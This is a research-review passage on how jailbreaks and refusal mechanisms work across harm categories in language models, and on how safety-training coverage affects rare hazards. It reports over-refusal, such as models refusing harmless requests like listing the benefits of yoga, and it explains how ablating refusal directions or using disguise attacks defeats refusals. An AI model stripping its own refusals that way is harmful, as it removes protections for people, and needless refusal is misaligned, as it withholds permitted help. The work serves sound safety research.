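"The Jailbreak Tax" measured how much jailbreaks reduce a model's accuracy. The test needed questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems and multiple-choice biosecurity questions, so the researchers first made models treat those subjects as forbidden. Some attacks barely reduced accuracy, while the worst cut it by 92% in mathematics.

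That protection is disappearing as models improve. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% at its highest reasoning setting. With the strongest attack, Opus 4.6 lost 2%. Averaged over all the models, the loss was 12.0% on the test that depended most on recalling facts and 21.8% on the one that needed the most reasoning. If a capable model gives poor answers about a rare hazard, it probably doesn't know the subject, and search can often fix that.

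### Scores that count any answer as a success

Many attack success rates measure only whether a model complies. In the example of fraud and a rare weapon, that rate would be 30% for fraud and 60% for the weapon, which makes the weapon look twice as risky. If the rate counted only useful answers, it would be higher for fraud.

The choice of score can matter far more than that. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight attacks on three open models. One attack was the most successful of the eight, at 96.0%, when every reply without a standard refusal phrase counted as a success. It was the least successful, at 2.7%, when a language model graded the replies by stricter criteria. For one of the models, the researchers read the 50 replies selected for grading and found that 31 only restated the request.

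The stricter criteria come from *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), which points out that a model gives useful help only if it is willing and able to do so. The criteria are whether the reply refuses, how specific it is and how convincing it is. They catch empty answers, but a specific and convincing answer can still be wrong. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six automatic graders with human labels and found that even the better graders had more trouble with ambiguous replies that weren't refusals.

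Errors like these could bias a comparison between common and rare hazards. A model that knows little about an obscure agent may still write a detailed, confident answer, and the grader is often another language model with similar gaps. Such a grader is more likely to miss mistakes about the obscure agent than about fraud, which would make the rare category look riskier than it is. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) criticizes such comparisons more broadly. It rejects an earlier study's conclusion that jailbreaks of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 worked best on political requests, arguing that the study's measurement was invalid.

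## Whether refusal is one shared mechanism or one for each harm category

If a model refuses every kind of harmful request through the same internal mechanism, safety training on common harms such as fraud and malware can also strengthen its refusals of rare ones, such as requests about an obscure weapon. If each harm category has its own mechanism, refusals about the weapon depend on the few training examples that cover it. Researchers have investigated this in open models by finding the activations or weights that refusals depend on and checking how much they overlap across categories.

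### One direction for every refusal

Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction by simple subtraction. They ran each of their 13 models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, recorded the activations, and took the difference of the averages:

*r* = average activations on harmful instructions − average activations on harmless instructions

They did this at many points in the network and kept the version that controlled refusal best on separate instructions. Adding *r* to the activations made the models refuse harmless requests. One declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. With *r* removed, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 79% of harmful requests, up from 7%. Llama-2 7B answered 80% without its default system prompt, a standing set of instructions that included safety guidelines, and 23% with it.

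This looks like strong evidence for a shared mechanism, but the method averages over harm categories. If category *k* makes up a share *s*ₖ of the harmful instructions, and *r*ₖ is the difference for that category alone, then

*r* = Σ *s*ₖ *r*ₖ

A category with one instruction out of 128 contributes less than 1% of the total. The categories might all have the same direction, or *r* might be an average of quite different ones. Researchers have to compute each category's direction separately to find out.

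### Eleven directions with nearly the same effect

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computes a direction for each of 11 sets of requests, using 32 requests from each set. Six sets cover safety and content policy, including hate speech and help with crime. The others cover requests that the model can't fulfil, requests too vague to answer, and harmless requests that sound dangerous.

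Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align, with 1 meaning they are identical and 0 meaning they are at right angles. In Gemma-2-9B, typical values were 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were close to 0. The safety directions were more similar to each other than to the other directions.

Refusal directions for different harm categories can share a substantial component even if every pair has a cosine of only 0.5. If 11 such directions have equal length, each has a cosine of 0.74 with their average. A twelfth direction that was left out of the average, but had a cosine of 0.5 with each of the others, would still have a cosine of 0.68 with it. So a rare category can benefit from a shared direction it didn't help to form, but only if its own direction is about as similar to the others as they are to one another. Nobody seems to have measured that similarity for a rare hazard.

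Joad and colleagues then amplified each direction in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They had selected the harmful test requests so that the models initially refused 50% of them. Amplifying any of the six safety directions raised this to between 93% and 100%, but the models also refused 97% to 100% of harmless requests. The choice of direction mainly changed the style of refusal, such as whether the model moralized or cited the law. The percentages are similar partly because the amplification was strong enough to make the models refuse nearly everything, but weaker amplification produced broadly the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

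Removing the directions produced much larger differences. This table gives the share of refused harmful requests that the models no longer refused:

| Direction removed | Qwen-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 6.5% | 19.1% | 0.4% |
| Inappropriate topics | 2.2% | 16.0% | 1.3% |
| Crime | 48.3% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| Mixture of all 11 sets | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

The simplified geometry may explain why the mixture works best. Removing the average of the 11 directions eliminates about 55% of each direction's squared length, while removing a single direction eliminates only 25% of any other's. Refusals therefore seem to share a large component, but also to have enough outside it to survive the removal of one category's direction.

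It is less clear how much of the refusal mechanism the safety categories share. Joad and colleagues also report that removing the direction derived from their main safety set made refusals collapse in the other safety sets, while 30% to 50% of refusals remained in the non-safety sets. That is hard to reconcile with their other results, in which removing the same direction overturned at most 14.1% of refusals.

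Sparse autoencoders showed a similar pattern in Gemma and Llama. A small core of features was active across many kinds of refusal, while a larger number, such as features for legal disclaimers, were active in only one or a few sets. These narrower features can affect whether a model refuses as well as how it does so. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports that removing features aligned with one category of refusal in Gemma-2-9B selectively reduced refusals in that category, though the study covers only two categories.

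Joad and colleagues read the activations just before the model began its answer. They point out that this captures the model's commitment to a response and may miss earlier features that respond to the request itself. The harm categories could therefore have much less in common at the stage where the model interprets the request.

### What triggers the shared features

*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) examined that earlier stage in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each of seven harm categories, it identified 20 features that refusals depended on. Seven of the 20 were shared by all the categories in Gemma, and ten in Llama. The rest appeared in only some categories and seemed to encode particular harms, such as violence or drugs.

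Suppressing the common features led to more harmful answers than suppressing a category's own specific features. In Llama, suppressing the specific features had little effect on whether the model refused. But suppressing them reduced the activity of the common features by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Suppressing 100 times as many random features reduced it by only 5% and 19%, respectively. Yeo and colleagues conclude that features for particular harms trigger a shared set of refusal features.

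This agrees with what Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where features for specific dangers feed into a general feature for harmful requests. It also means that a rare hazard leads to refusal only if something in the model recognizes it and activates the general mechanism. Sparse autoencoders often have no feature for a rare concept, so they are a poor tool for checking whether the model can recognize the hazard in this way.

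A broader concept could trigger refusal. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* (2025) tested Gemma-2-2B on three requests near the border between refusal and compliance, including one about a laboratory experiment. The model complied with all three. When the researchers strengthened a feature for infectious disease, however, the model refused the laboratory request in words that fitted that subject. A model might therefore refuse a request about an obscure pathogen if the request activates a feature for the general subject strongly enough.

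### Recognizing harm and refusing are separate

A model can also recognize harm without refusing. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared activations at the end of the user's instruction with those at the end of the whole prompt, which includes markers that follow the instruction. At the end of the instruction, activations for harmful requests that the model answered resembled those for other harmful requests. By the end of the prompt, they resembled those for harmless requests that the model answered.

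The researchers computed a harmfulness direction at the earlier position. Its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was about 0.1 in Llama 2. To test whether the two directions do different things, they gave models a harmless request and asked whether it could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

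The result holds better in some models than in others. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) repeated the test and found that the harm direction reversed 33% of judgements in Qwen2.5-14B. In Llama-3.1-8B, an initial effect of 23% disappeared under stricter controls. The study also tested what refusal depends on in four models and found that it was harm in two and moral content more broadly in one, while the fourth was inconclusive. If refusal depends on moral content, a dry technical question about an obscure agent might not trigger it.

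The finding most relevant to rare hazards comes from the researchers' summary of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, which reports that the harmfulness direction can differ between types of risk, while the refusal direction changes less. So harm categories share the refusal stage more than the earlier stage, in which the model recognizes the harm.

### A shared mechanism for producing harmful answers

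Refusal is only half of what determines whether a user gets harmful help, since the model must also be able to write the answer. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism, Shared Across Harm Types*, studied that ability in three open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Their experiment had four steps:

1. They disabled each model's refusals and collected its answers to 412 harmful requests.
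2. They estimated how much each parameter helped to produce those answers, and how much it mattered for 412 ordinary instructions.
3. They set to zero the parameters that were important for harmful answers but not for ordinary ones. These were about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the total, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 parameters in the smallest model.
4. They attacked the altered models with eight kinds of jailbreak and graded the answers to new harmful requests by how specific and relevant they were.

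The test requests came from five categories: adult content, hate speech, malware, physical harm and privacy violation. Harmfulness fell sharply in all three models, while most general abilities remained largely intact. The largest side effect was on instruction following, partly because the altered models refused too much.

To test whether the harm types share parameters, the researchers selected parameters using examples from one category and measured the effect on another. They removed any example that belonged to both, such as a request for malware that steals personal data. Parameters selected from malware answers alone still substantially reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm. The sets of parameters for different harms overlapped considerably with each other but almost not at all with those for trivia questions.

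Orgad and colleagues say this shows that the parameters are necessary for producing harmful answers but not sufficient. The model largely loses the ability when they are removed, but it stops working altogether if they are all it keeps. Writing malware also requires general abilities such as grammar and programming, which the experiment deliberately left in place.

Refusals and harmful answers depend on largely different parameters. Removing either set impaired the corresponding ability and left the other mostly intact, so the result doesn't show that refusals share a mechanism across harm categories. It does suggest another way to protect against rare harms, since a developer might be able to suppress harmful answers about a hazard without any examples of it.

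This may not work for niche weapons, for two reasons. First, the separation between harmful and ordinary abilities seems to come from safety training. In a series of OLMo models saved at successive stages of training, the separation extended beyond refusal only from the stage where developers trained the model to prefer acceptable answers. If it forms around the subjects a model learned to refuse, an obscure hazard might fall outside it. Second, a technical answer about a rare agent may rely mostly on ordinary scientific abilities, which the method is designed to protect. None of the five test categories specifically covered chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

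### Recognition is the likely weak link

These studies suggest that a model can refuse rare harms through the same mechanism as common ones, once it has recognized them. Recognizing them depends on more specific concepts, which the model may have learned poorly from a few examples. Recognition is therefore probably the step most likely to fail for rare harms, but this is an inference, because none of these studies compared categories by frequency.

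The designs of these studies tend to exclude rare or weakly defended categories. Joad and colleagues used the same number of requests for each direction. Yeo and colleagues started with 11 harm categories and kept the seven in which the models already refused over 80% of requests. Orgad and colleagues tested transfer from a category only if it had at least 50 usable examples. A category that triggers refusal only weakly could easily have missed these cutoffs.

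Some evidence suggests that models recognize many kinds of harm in a similar way. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained a separate probe for each of 55 narrow kinds of harm, including weapons and employment scams, in Llama-3.1-8B. In all but one layer, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the variation among the probes. Accuracy was generally similar across the kinds of harm. If a rare hazard also registers along that direction, the model could recognize it as harmful without knowing much about it.

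However, each probe learned from only ten harmful prompts and a baseline of ten harmless ones. The shared direction might partly reflect differences in style between the two sources of prompts. Average accuracy fell from 90% on similar prompts to 65% on prompts from other datasets, which fits that explanation. Probes trained after the researchers had removed the original directions were still accurate, so the representation of harm isn't confined to one direction.

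*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) trained a readout on 10,583 harmful prompts to tell ten harm categories apart. The readout's score for a category is the probability that it ranks a random prompt from that category above a random prompt from outside it, so 0.5 is chance. Scores ranged from 0.889 for harassment to 0.972 for hate. Suicide and self-harm, with only 38 test prompts, scored 0.949. A familiar harm can evidently be harder to identify than one with fewer examples, perhaps because it is often unclear what counts as harassment. These scores measure how well the readout tells one harm from another, but a model may not need to make that distinction to refuse.

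Good scores can also come from wording alone. The readout already averaged 0.903 at the first layer, before the model had done much processing. *harmfulness directions in olmo 1*, an exploratory forum post, rewrote prompts to remove overlapping vocabulary. Scores for some categories at early stages of training then fell from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8. Scores for violence and privacy were nearly perfect even in an untrained network, so some superficial clue must have remained. A probe that relies on familiar words could work on requests about ordinary bombs but fail on requests about a chemical or biological agent with an unfamiliar name.

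The most direct evidence that models recognize hazards poorly comes from biology questions. *BioRefusalAudit* (2026) tested several small models on requests with different levels of hazard, and only Llama 3.2 1B refused meaningfully more often as the hazard rose. Two others flagged 83% to 87% of benign biology requests as hazardous. Some models refused questions about growing psilocybin mushrooms, which are illegal but not biologically toxic, more often than questions about hazardous biology. The study suggests that refusal depends more on a topic's legality and cultural prominence than on its danger. If so, models would be less likely to refuse requests about obscure hazards, although larger models may well judge danger better.

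### What rare languages show about the two stages

The nearest test of rarity compares languages instead of harm categories. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, translated harmful and harmless requests into languages with little digital text and gave them to Qwen2.5-14B. The silhouette score in this table measures how clearly the activations separate the two kinds of request, with higher values meaning better separation:

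| Language | Harmful requests answered | Silhouette score | Answered after adding the English refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 0.356 | |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 0.169 | 1% |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 0.046 | 41% |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 0.065 | 43% |

The model refused less reliably in languages where it separated harmful from harmless requests poorly, as we would expect if it fails to refuse because it fails to recognize harm. Directions computed from Bashkir or Tajik requests were also too weak or noisy to control refusal reliably in any language. But the English direction cut harmful answers in both languages by about half. The model evidently had a refusal mechanism that works in these languages, but ordinary requests in them didn't activate it enough.

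Adding the refusal direction stopped nearly all the harmful answers in Belarusian, but not in Bashkir or Tajik. It might have done so in those languages too if the only problem were recognizing harmful requests. Some later step also seems to be weak, unless adding the same direction more strongly would have been enough. An obscure hazard described in English is a milder case, because the model understands everything else in the request.

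*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) provides evidence against attributing uneven refusals to a failure to recognize harm. In a model that handles English and several Indian languages, the middle layers detected harm in every language, but refusals were still uneven. The changes that produced a refusal came in later layers and were almost at right angles to the direction representing harm. When the researchers added that harm direction in a middle layer, its effect disappeared before the output. Detection wasn't perfectly even either. The harm signal was stronger in English, and a probe was about seven percentage points more accurate there. Even so, the result shows that a model can detect harm in a less familiar setting and still fail to refuse.

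### A shared point of failure

A mechanism that protects every category also gives attackers a single target. Removing the refusal direction or the mixture of 11 directions made models comply with many kinds of requests they had refused, and a rare category that relies on the same mechanism would lose its protection too.

Ordinary jailbreaks can have a similar effect without access to the weights. Yeo and colleagues compared disguised harmful requests with plainly worded versions. When the disguise worked, the activity of the common refusal features was 73% lower in Gemma and 40% lower in Llama. The activity of the harm features fell by 49% in Gemma but only 10% in Llama, so Llama's recognition of harm stayed mostly intact. Zhao and colleagues also found that the harmfulness signal survived some jailbreaks. A detector that reads this signal in Qwen2 caught 75% of persuasion-based jailbreaks,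 while Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier, caught 17.8%.

Whether such attacks defeat refusals about rare hazards more easily depends on how strongly each category activates the shared features. Suppose a model refuses when the refusal signal is above 1, and a common hazard produces a signal of 3 while a rare one produces 1.5, so the model refuses both when asked directly. An attack that reduces the signal by 40% leaves 1.8 for the common hazard and 0.9 for the rare one, so the model still refuses only the common one. An attack that reduces it by 73% leaves 0.81 and 0.41, and both refusals fail. Refusals about rare hazards could therefore be more fragile even if all categories share one mechanism, but a test that used only strong attacks would miss the difference.

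Developers can't solve this just by making the shared mechanism more sensitive. When Joad and colleagues amplified refusal, refusals of harmless requests rose too. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, found that mistaken refusals in Llama-3.1-8B have directions that depend on the task, such as translation, while correct refusals share one direction. This suggests developers could correct the mistakes task by task. When the researchers did this, it damaged correct refusals less than removing the shared direction did.

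*HARC* instead strengthens the link between detecting harm and refusing. It trains the model's harmfulness and refusal directions to work together, which improved safety without sacrificing general abilities. For a rare hazard, this should help if the model detects the harm but fails to refuse, but not if it doesn't detect the harm.

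## Harm categories that safety training covers thinly

If all refusals depend on one shared mechanism, a harm category with few safety-training examples might still get good protection from the examples in other categories. Kumar and colleagues have the most direct evidence on this, because they published each category's share of the training data and the share of its harmful requests that the trained models answered.

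### Twelve categories and one training set

Kumar and colleagues started with versions of LLaMA-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B with their refusals removed, which answered 73% to 94% of harmful requests. They retrained these models with DPO on about 70% of their cleaned set of 10,931 pairs and kept the rest for validation and testing.

DPO compares the model with a frozen copy, the reference model. For a safe response *y*⁺ and an unsafe response *y*⁻ to the same request, the margin is

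*m* = ln(π(*y*⁺) / π₀(*y*⁺)) − ln(π(*y*⁻) / π₀(*y*⁻))

where π is the probability that the model gives a response and π₀ is the reference model's probability. The loss for the pair is ln(1 + e^(−β*m*)), where β is a constant. Training reduces the average loss over all pairs, so a category with 1% of the pairs starts with roughly 1% of the influence on the model.

The researchers then tested the models on AdvBench, SORRY-Bench and HEx-PHI, three public collections of harmful requests. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, sorted the training and test requests into categories and judged the answers. It agreed with human raters on 93% of 200 answers. In 13 of the 14 disagreements it had passed a harmful answer as safe, so the true failure rates are probably a little higher than these:

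| Harm category | Share of training data | Share of test requests | Harmful requests answered, standard DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate, harassment, violence | 27.4% | 17.3% | 7.1% |
| Illegal activity | 26.1% | 24.8% | 21.6% |
| Physical harm | 12.2% | 11.4% | 8.3% |
| Other / not clearly harmful | 10.6% | 4.4% | 51.8% |
| Privacy violation | 10.0% | 3.4% | 9.8% |
| Economic harm | 3.4% | 7.6% | 32.6% |
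| Fraud, deception | 2.5% | 6.4% | 36.2% |
| Malware, cyberattacks | 2.1% | 11.8% | 24.2% |
| Adult sexual content | 2.1% | 3.9% | 19.3% |
| Political campaigning | 1.7% | 3.9% | 43.5% |
| Unqualified professional advice | 1.3% | 3.2% | 42.3% |
| Child sexual abuse | 0.9% | 1.8% | 0.0% |

Overall, the models answered 29.7% of requests in categories with under 5% of the training data and 16.5% in the other categories. These rates are for direct requests, so they measure baseline failure rather than fragility. Kumar and colleagues also attacked the models with five jailbreaks but didn't publish those results by category.

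### How much of the gap is due to coverage?

The 16.5% rate for the well-covered group includes requests that GPT-4o-mini classified as "other / not clearly harmful", many of which may not warrant a refusal. If we exclude them and weight each remaining category by its share of the test requests, the rate falls to 13.8%.

Political campaigning and unqualified professional advice distort the comparison in the opposite direction. Safety training covers both thinly, but they are also borderline harms. Writing a campaign speech or explaining a tax rule is usually fine, so refusal is less clearly warranted and judges can more easily disagree. Without these two categories, the rate for the thinly covered group falls to 26.7%, still about twice the rate for the well-covered group.

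The pattern is less reliable across individual categories, because its apparent strength depends on a few small ones. Over the 11 harm categories, the rank correlation between training share and failure rate is about −0.34. A value of −1 would mean that categories with less data always fail more often, and 0 would mean no consistent relation. Leaving out child sexual abuse changes the correlation to −0.78, while leaving out the two borderline categories instead changes it to −0.12.

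Child sexual abuse has the least training data, roughly 100 of the 10,931 pairs, and no failures. Thin coverage alone evidently doesn't make refusals fail, but it's unclear why this category held up. Training on other harms may have carried over. The models may also have refused because the harm is extreme and few such requests have an innocent reading. Or they may already have refused these requests before retraining. They refused some harmful requests then, but Kumar and colleagues don't give those earlier rates by category. If severity is the reason, refusals about niche weapons should also hold up, at least when the request makes its purpose plain, but if the reason is familiar vocabulary, that wouldn't protect refusals about an obscure agent.

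Illegal activity, by contrast, makes up 26.1% of the training data, but the models answered 21.6% of requests in that category. That is a higher rate than for adult sexual content, which makes up 2.1% of the data. Excluding "other" requests, illegal activity accounts for about two thirds of the failures in the well-covered group. The category is so broad that the training data may contain few examples of particular crimes. The same problem applies to weapons, which have no category in the taxonomy. A request about a nerve agent would probably count as physical harm or illegal activity, both of which look well covered.

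The test requests differed from the training requests in more than topic. A simple classifier trained to tell the two apart scored at least 0.96 on every benchmark, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some failures in thinly covered categories may therefore come from unfamiliar wording.

### Better results from the same examples

Kumar and colleagues' main aim was to improve DPO. Their method, Staged-Competence, changes the order of the training pairs:

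1. Before training, the model answers each request, and the researchers measure whether its answer is closer to the safe or the unsafe response.
2. They sort the pairs from easiest to hardest and divide them into three stages.
3. Within each stage, training begins with the easiest pairs and gradually adds harder ones.
4. After each stage, the current model becomes the new reference model.

Changing the reference resets the margins to zero. Without the reset, a pair the model already handled well would have a large margin and almost no further effect on training.

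This table compares the groups under both methods, weighting categories by their share of the test requests:

| Categories included | Thinly covered, standard | Well covered, standard | Thinly covered, staged | Well covered, staged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 29.7% | 16.5% | 7.5% | 4.4% |
| Without "other" | 29.7% | 13.8% | 7.5% | 2.3% |
| Also without the two borderline harms | 26.7% | 13.8% | 5.5% | 2.3% |

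No category got extra examples, and the sorting ignores categories. The researchers could therefore have avoided most of the failures in thinly covered categories with the data they already had, much as rebalancing helped rare image classes without new pictures. Without the "other" requests, both failure rates fell a lot, but the thin categories went from failing about twice as often as the well-covered ones to failing over three times as often.

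The gap to close was even smaller for the original versions of the three models, which still had their developers' safety training. After the same standard DPO, they answered at most 6.7% of requests on any of the benchmarks. With an overall rate that low, only a category that makes up a small part of the test could fail very often.

A larger dataset did not help by itself. Kumar and colleagues built one with 45,175 pairs from BeaverTails, another public collection. After standard DPO on this set, LLaMA answered 72% of harmful requests, averaged over the benchmarks, compared with about 22% after training on the smaller set. For Qwen, the figures were 59% and about 38%. The new pairs were noisier, and they came from only 4,617 distinct requests. The number of examples is a poor measure of coverage if many of them repeat the same request or are mislabeled.

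### Leaving a category out

A harder test is to remove a category from the training data and see whether the safeguard still works on it. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) does this with a small guard classifier, a model that labels requests as safe or unsafe. The researchers picked four topics at random from WildGuardMix, a public dataset, and trained a version of the classifier without them. The F1 scores below combine how many unsafe requests the classifier catches with how many of its alarms are correct:

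| Topic | Topic in training data | Topic left out |
|---|---|---|
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 |
| Disinformation | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Fraud and illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 |
| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 |

The classifier needed hardly any examples for three of the four topics. The training data covered something similar to disinformation, since WildGuardMix has a separate topic for material harm from misinformation. Copyright has no obviously similar topic, and a request for the text of a novel doesn't sound threatening. If all the copyright test prompts were unsafe, a score of 62.2 means the classifier caught only about 45% of them, down from about 77%.

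Whether an obscure weapon is more like violence or copyright probably depends on the request. A request that mentions killing people resembles the many violent requests in the training data. A dry technical question whose only sign of danger is an unfamiliar name is closer to the copyright case, and a classifier may need examples of that hazard to catch it. The test set mixed ordinary unsafe prompts with adversarial ones, but the scores for each topic don't separate the two, so we can't tell whether the three successful topics became easier to jailbreak.

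Few experiments seem to leave a harm category out of a model's refusal training. In *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior*, Han, Qian and colleagues (2025) instead left out a whole benchmark when training an add-on system. The system has a detector that reads the model's activations and a "refusal head", a set of extra weights that makes refusals more likely when the detector is triggered. Without the system, Llama-3.1-8B answered 58% of the requests in SORRY-Bench. It answered 30% with a refusal head trained only on another benchmark, TrustLLM, 13% with one trained only on SORRY-Bench, and 7% with one trained on both.

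Refusals therefore carried over to new requests, but not completely. Variety in the training data also seems to matter, since a refusal head trained on SORRY-Bench, which has 45 harm categories, did slightly better on TrustLLM than one trained on TrustLLM itself. The experiment varied only the refusal head's data, so it doesn't show whether the detector could recognize kinds of harm absent from its training data.

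Han and colleagues found that the detector was least accurate on environmental crimes, financial advice and religious promotion. They suggest these topics may be underrepresented in pretraining data. That seems unlikely for finance and religion, which people write about constantly. A better explanation may be that safety datasets rarely treat these topics as harmful, or that it is often unclear whether they are.

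Guard classifiers seem to do better on severe harms. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested them on categories from the European Union's AI Act and found that attacks succeeded less often in the most serious ones. Performance varied widely across all categories, which *Poly-Guard* interprets as a sign that developers cover some risks too thinly. Developers may give severe harms extra attention, or those harms may be easier to spot, and either could hide the effect of thin coverage.

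### What safety datasets contain

Public datasets make it hard to check how well safety training covers niche weapons. PKU-SafeRLHF, one of the two sources for Kumar and colleagues' training set, has 19 harm categories. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) lists them all. They include animal abuse, human trafficking and endangering national security, but not chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. WildGuardMix has no such category either. Both datasets may well contain examples about these weapons, but nobody can count them from the category labels.

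The shares also differ widely between datasets. *The Safety Operator* (2026) describes 200 synthetic pairs of harmful and harmless requests, with quotas for each category. Fraud and deception got 23%, compared with 2.5% in Kumar and colleagues' data. Physical harm and weapons together got 14%, drug and chemical synthesis 5%, and self-harm 3%, or six pairs. Whoever builds the dataset therefore chooses how rare a harm is in safety training, and this need not match how often people write about the harm or ask an AI for help with it.

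Some developers rebalance their training data across harm types. *DT-Guard* (2026), a guard classifier with 811,897 training examples, limited the most common of nine risk types and kept the sparse ones that its developers considered critical. A dataset can also have too few refusals. This happened in *Aegis2.0* (2025) because Mistral-7B, an older model that wrote responses for it, often complied with harmful requests. The developers used a different model to write 5,200 synthetic refusals, including replies that explain the danger or offer safer help.

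Even a category with plenty of examples can have gaps. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) tests refusals with templates, which are sentences with a blank for a particular person, object or place. Changing only the word in the blank often changed whether the model refused. Templates that failed with some words but not others produced between 60% and 100% of all unsafe answers, and testing one word per template missed about half of the templates that could fail. Testing weapons refusals with only well-known weapons could therefore miss failures on less familiar ones.

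### How few examples can be enough?

A model sometimes needs very few safety examples to keep refusing harmful requests after further training. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, studied models that refuse far fewer harmful requests after training on reasoning problems in subjects such as mathematics. The original models answered under 5% of harmful requests, and the reasoning versions answered between 60% and 95%. When the researchers retrained one of these models with 50 safety examples mixed into its 1,000 science and mathematics problems, it refused over 95% of harmful requests.

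Fifty random examples can't cover every kind of harm in the tests, so the model must have generalized from them. But it came from a model with ordinary safety training, and the reasoning models could still identify harmful requests with 95% to 99% accuracy when asked to. The examples therefore only had to restore the link between recognizing harm and refusing. A model that has never learned that an obscure agent is dangerous would need to learn that as well.

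The effect of reducing the training data varied among Kumar and colleagues' models, which had also lost their refusals. When staged training used half as many pairs, LLaMA's average failure rate rose from 11% to 12%, while Qwen's rose from 4% to 46%. Each figure comes from a single training run, but no fixed number of examples seems to be enough for every model.

*Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) cites earlier evidence that a small amount of safety data helps a lot, but that more than about 2,000 examples makes a model refuse more harmless requests. It uses a sparse autoencoder to choose examples that cover as many safety-related features as possible, and adds harmless requests that look dangerous. This is a sensible way to cover thin categories without a huge dataset, but it could miss the rarest hazards because sparse autoencoders often have no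 feature for them.

### Abilities that safety training does not reach

In 2023, Wei and colleagues coined the term "mismatched generalization" for cases where a model can handle an input that its safety training doesn't cover. Most of their examples disguise an ordinary harmful request, for instance by encoding it, but one depends on subject matter instead. It asks for an article in the style of a website that the model had probably seen in pretraining but that safety training had probably not covered. The rarity hypothesis predicts the same gap for niche hazards. Wei and colleagues concluded that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect, and warned that the gap could widen if larger models gain abilities faster than safety training covers them.

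More training examples of a rare hazard might reduce failures on direct requests while doing little about disguised ones. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Routine Compliance*, trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on 2,500 plainly unsafe requests and 2,500 sensitive but harmless ones. The model's failure rate stayed at 83% on WildJailbreak, a set of disguised requests, but fell from 59% to 38% on another benchmark. Training it instead on 72,000 trick questions, almost none of them about safety, lowered the WildJailbreak failure rate to 72%.

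Models also learn less about the rarest subjects, so the gap between what they have learned and what safety training covers is not necessarily widest there. The worst case is a hazard common enough for the model to have learned the useful facts but rare enough that safety training never covered it.

### Rarely written languages

This is easier to see across languages than across hazards, because researchers can translate the same request and count how much text each language has. *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues, 2025) reports that English made up 43.42% of the text in one 2024 release of Common Crawl, a collection of web pages that many developers use for pretraining, while Tamil made up 0.047% and Welsh 0.012%. Safety data is also scarce, and the public multilingual sets that *BabelSafe* (2026) describes cover at most 28 languages.

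Lemofouet and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, 500 harmful requests in Hausa, a West African language. The model refused all of them, but 96% of the refusals were low quality, and it was little help with harmless requests because it could barely write Hausa. After fine-tuning on 3,000 hand-corrected examples, it wrongly refused 40.5% of harmless requests. Adding 7,000 machine-translated examples reduced this to 24.5% and made its Hausa more fluent. The model refused every harmful request at each stage, so the experiment can't show whether the extra data made it safer.

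Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, looked inside models of similar size. They took the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless requests in English, *r*ₑ, and the same difference in another language, *r*ₗ. The share of the English signal that remains in the other language is

(*r*ₑ · *r*ₗ) / (*r*ₑ · *r*ₑ)

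The result was about 1% for Hausa in Qwen2.5 and below 10% for nearly every combination of model and language, including Twi and Amharic. Swahili in Llama was the exception at 27%, but the figure for Swahili in Mistral was negative, so the amount of text in a language can't be the whole explanation. Oppong and colleagues didn't measure refusals in this test, but their result fits the idea that Qwen appeared safe in Hausa because of incompetence.

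*LSR* (Faruna, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful requests in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, which has the least text online. Mismatched generalization predicts this order, but the evidence is weak. The test used only 14 requests per language, and the English requests were blunt while the others were set in stories or cultural contexts. The scoring also looked for English refusal phrases, so it could have counted a refusal in Igala as a harmful answer.

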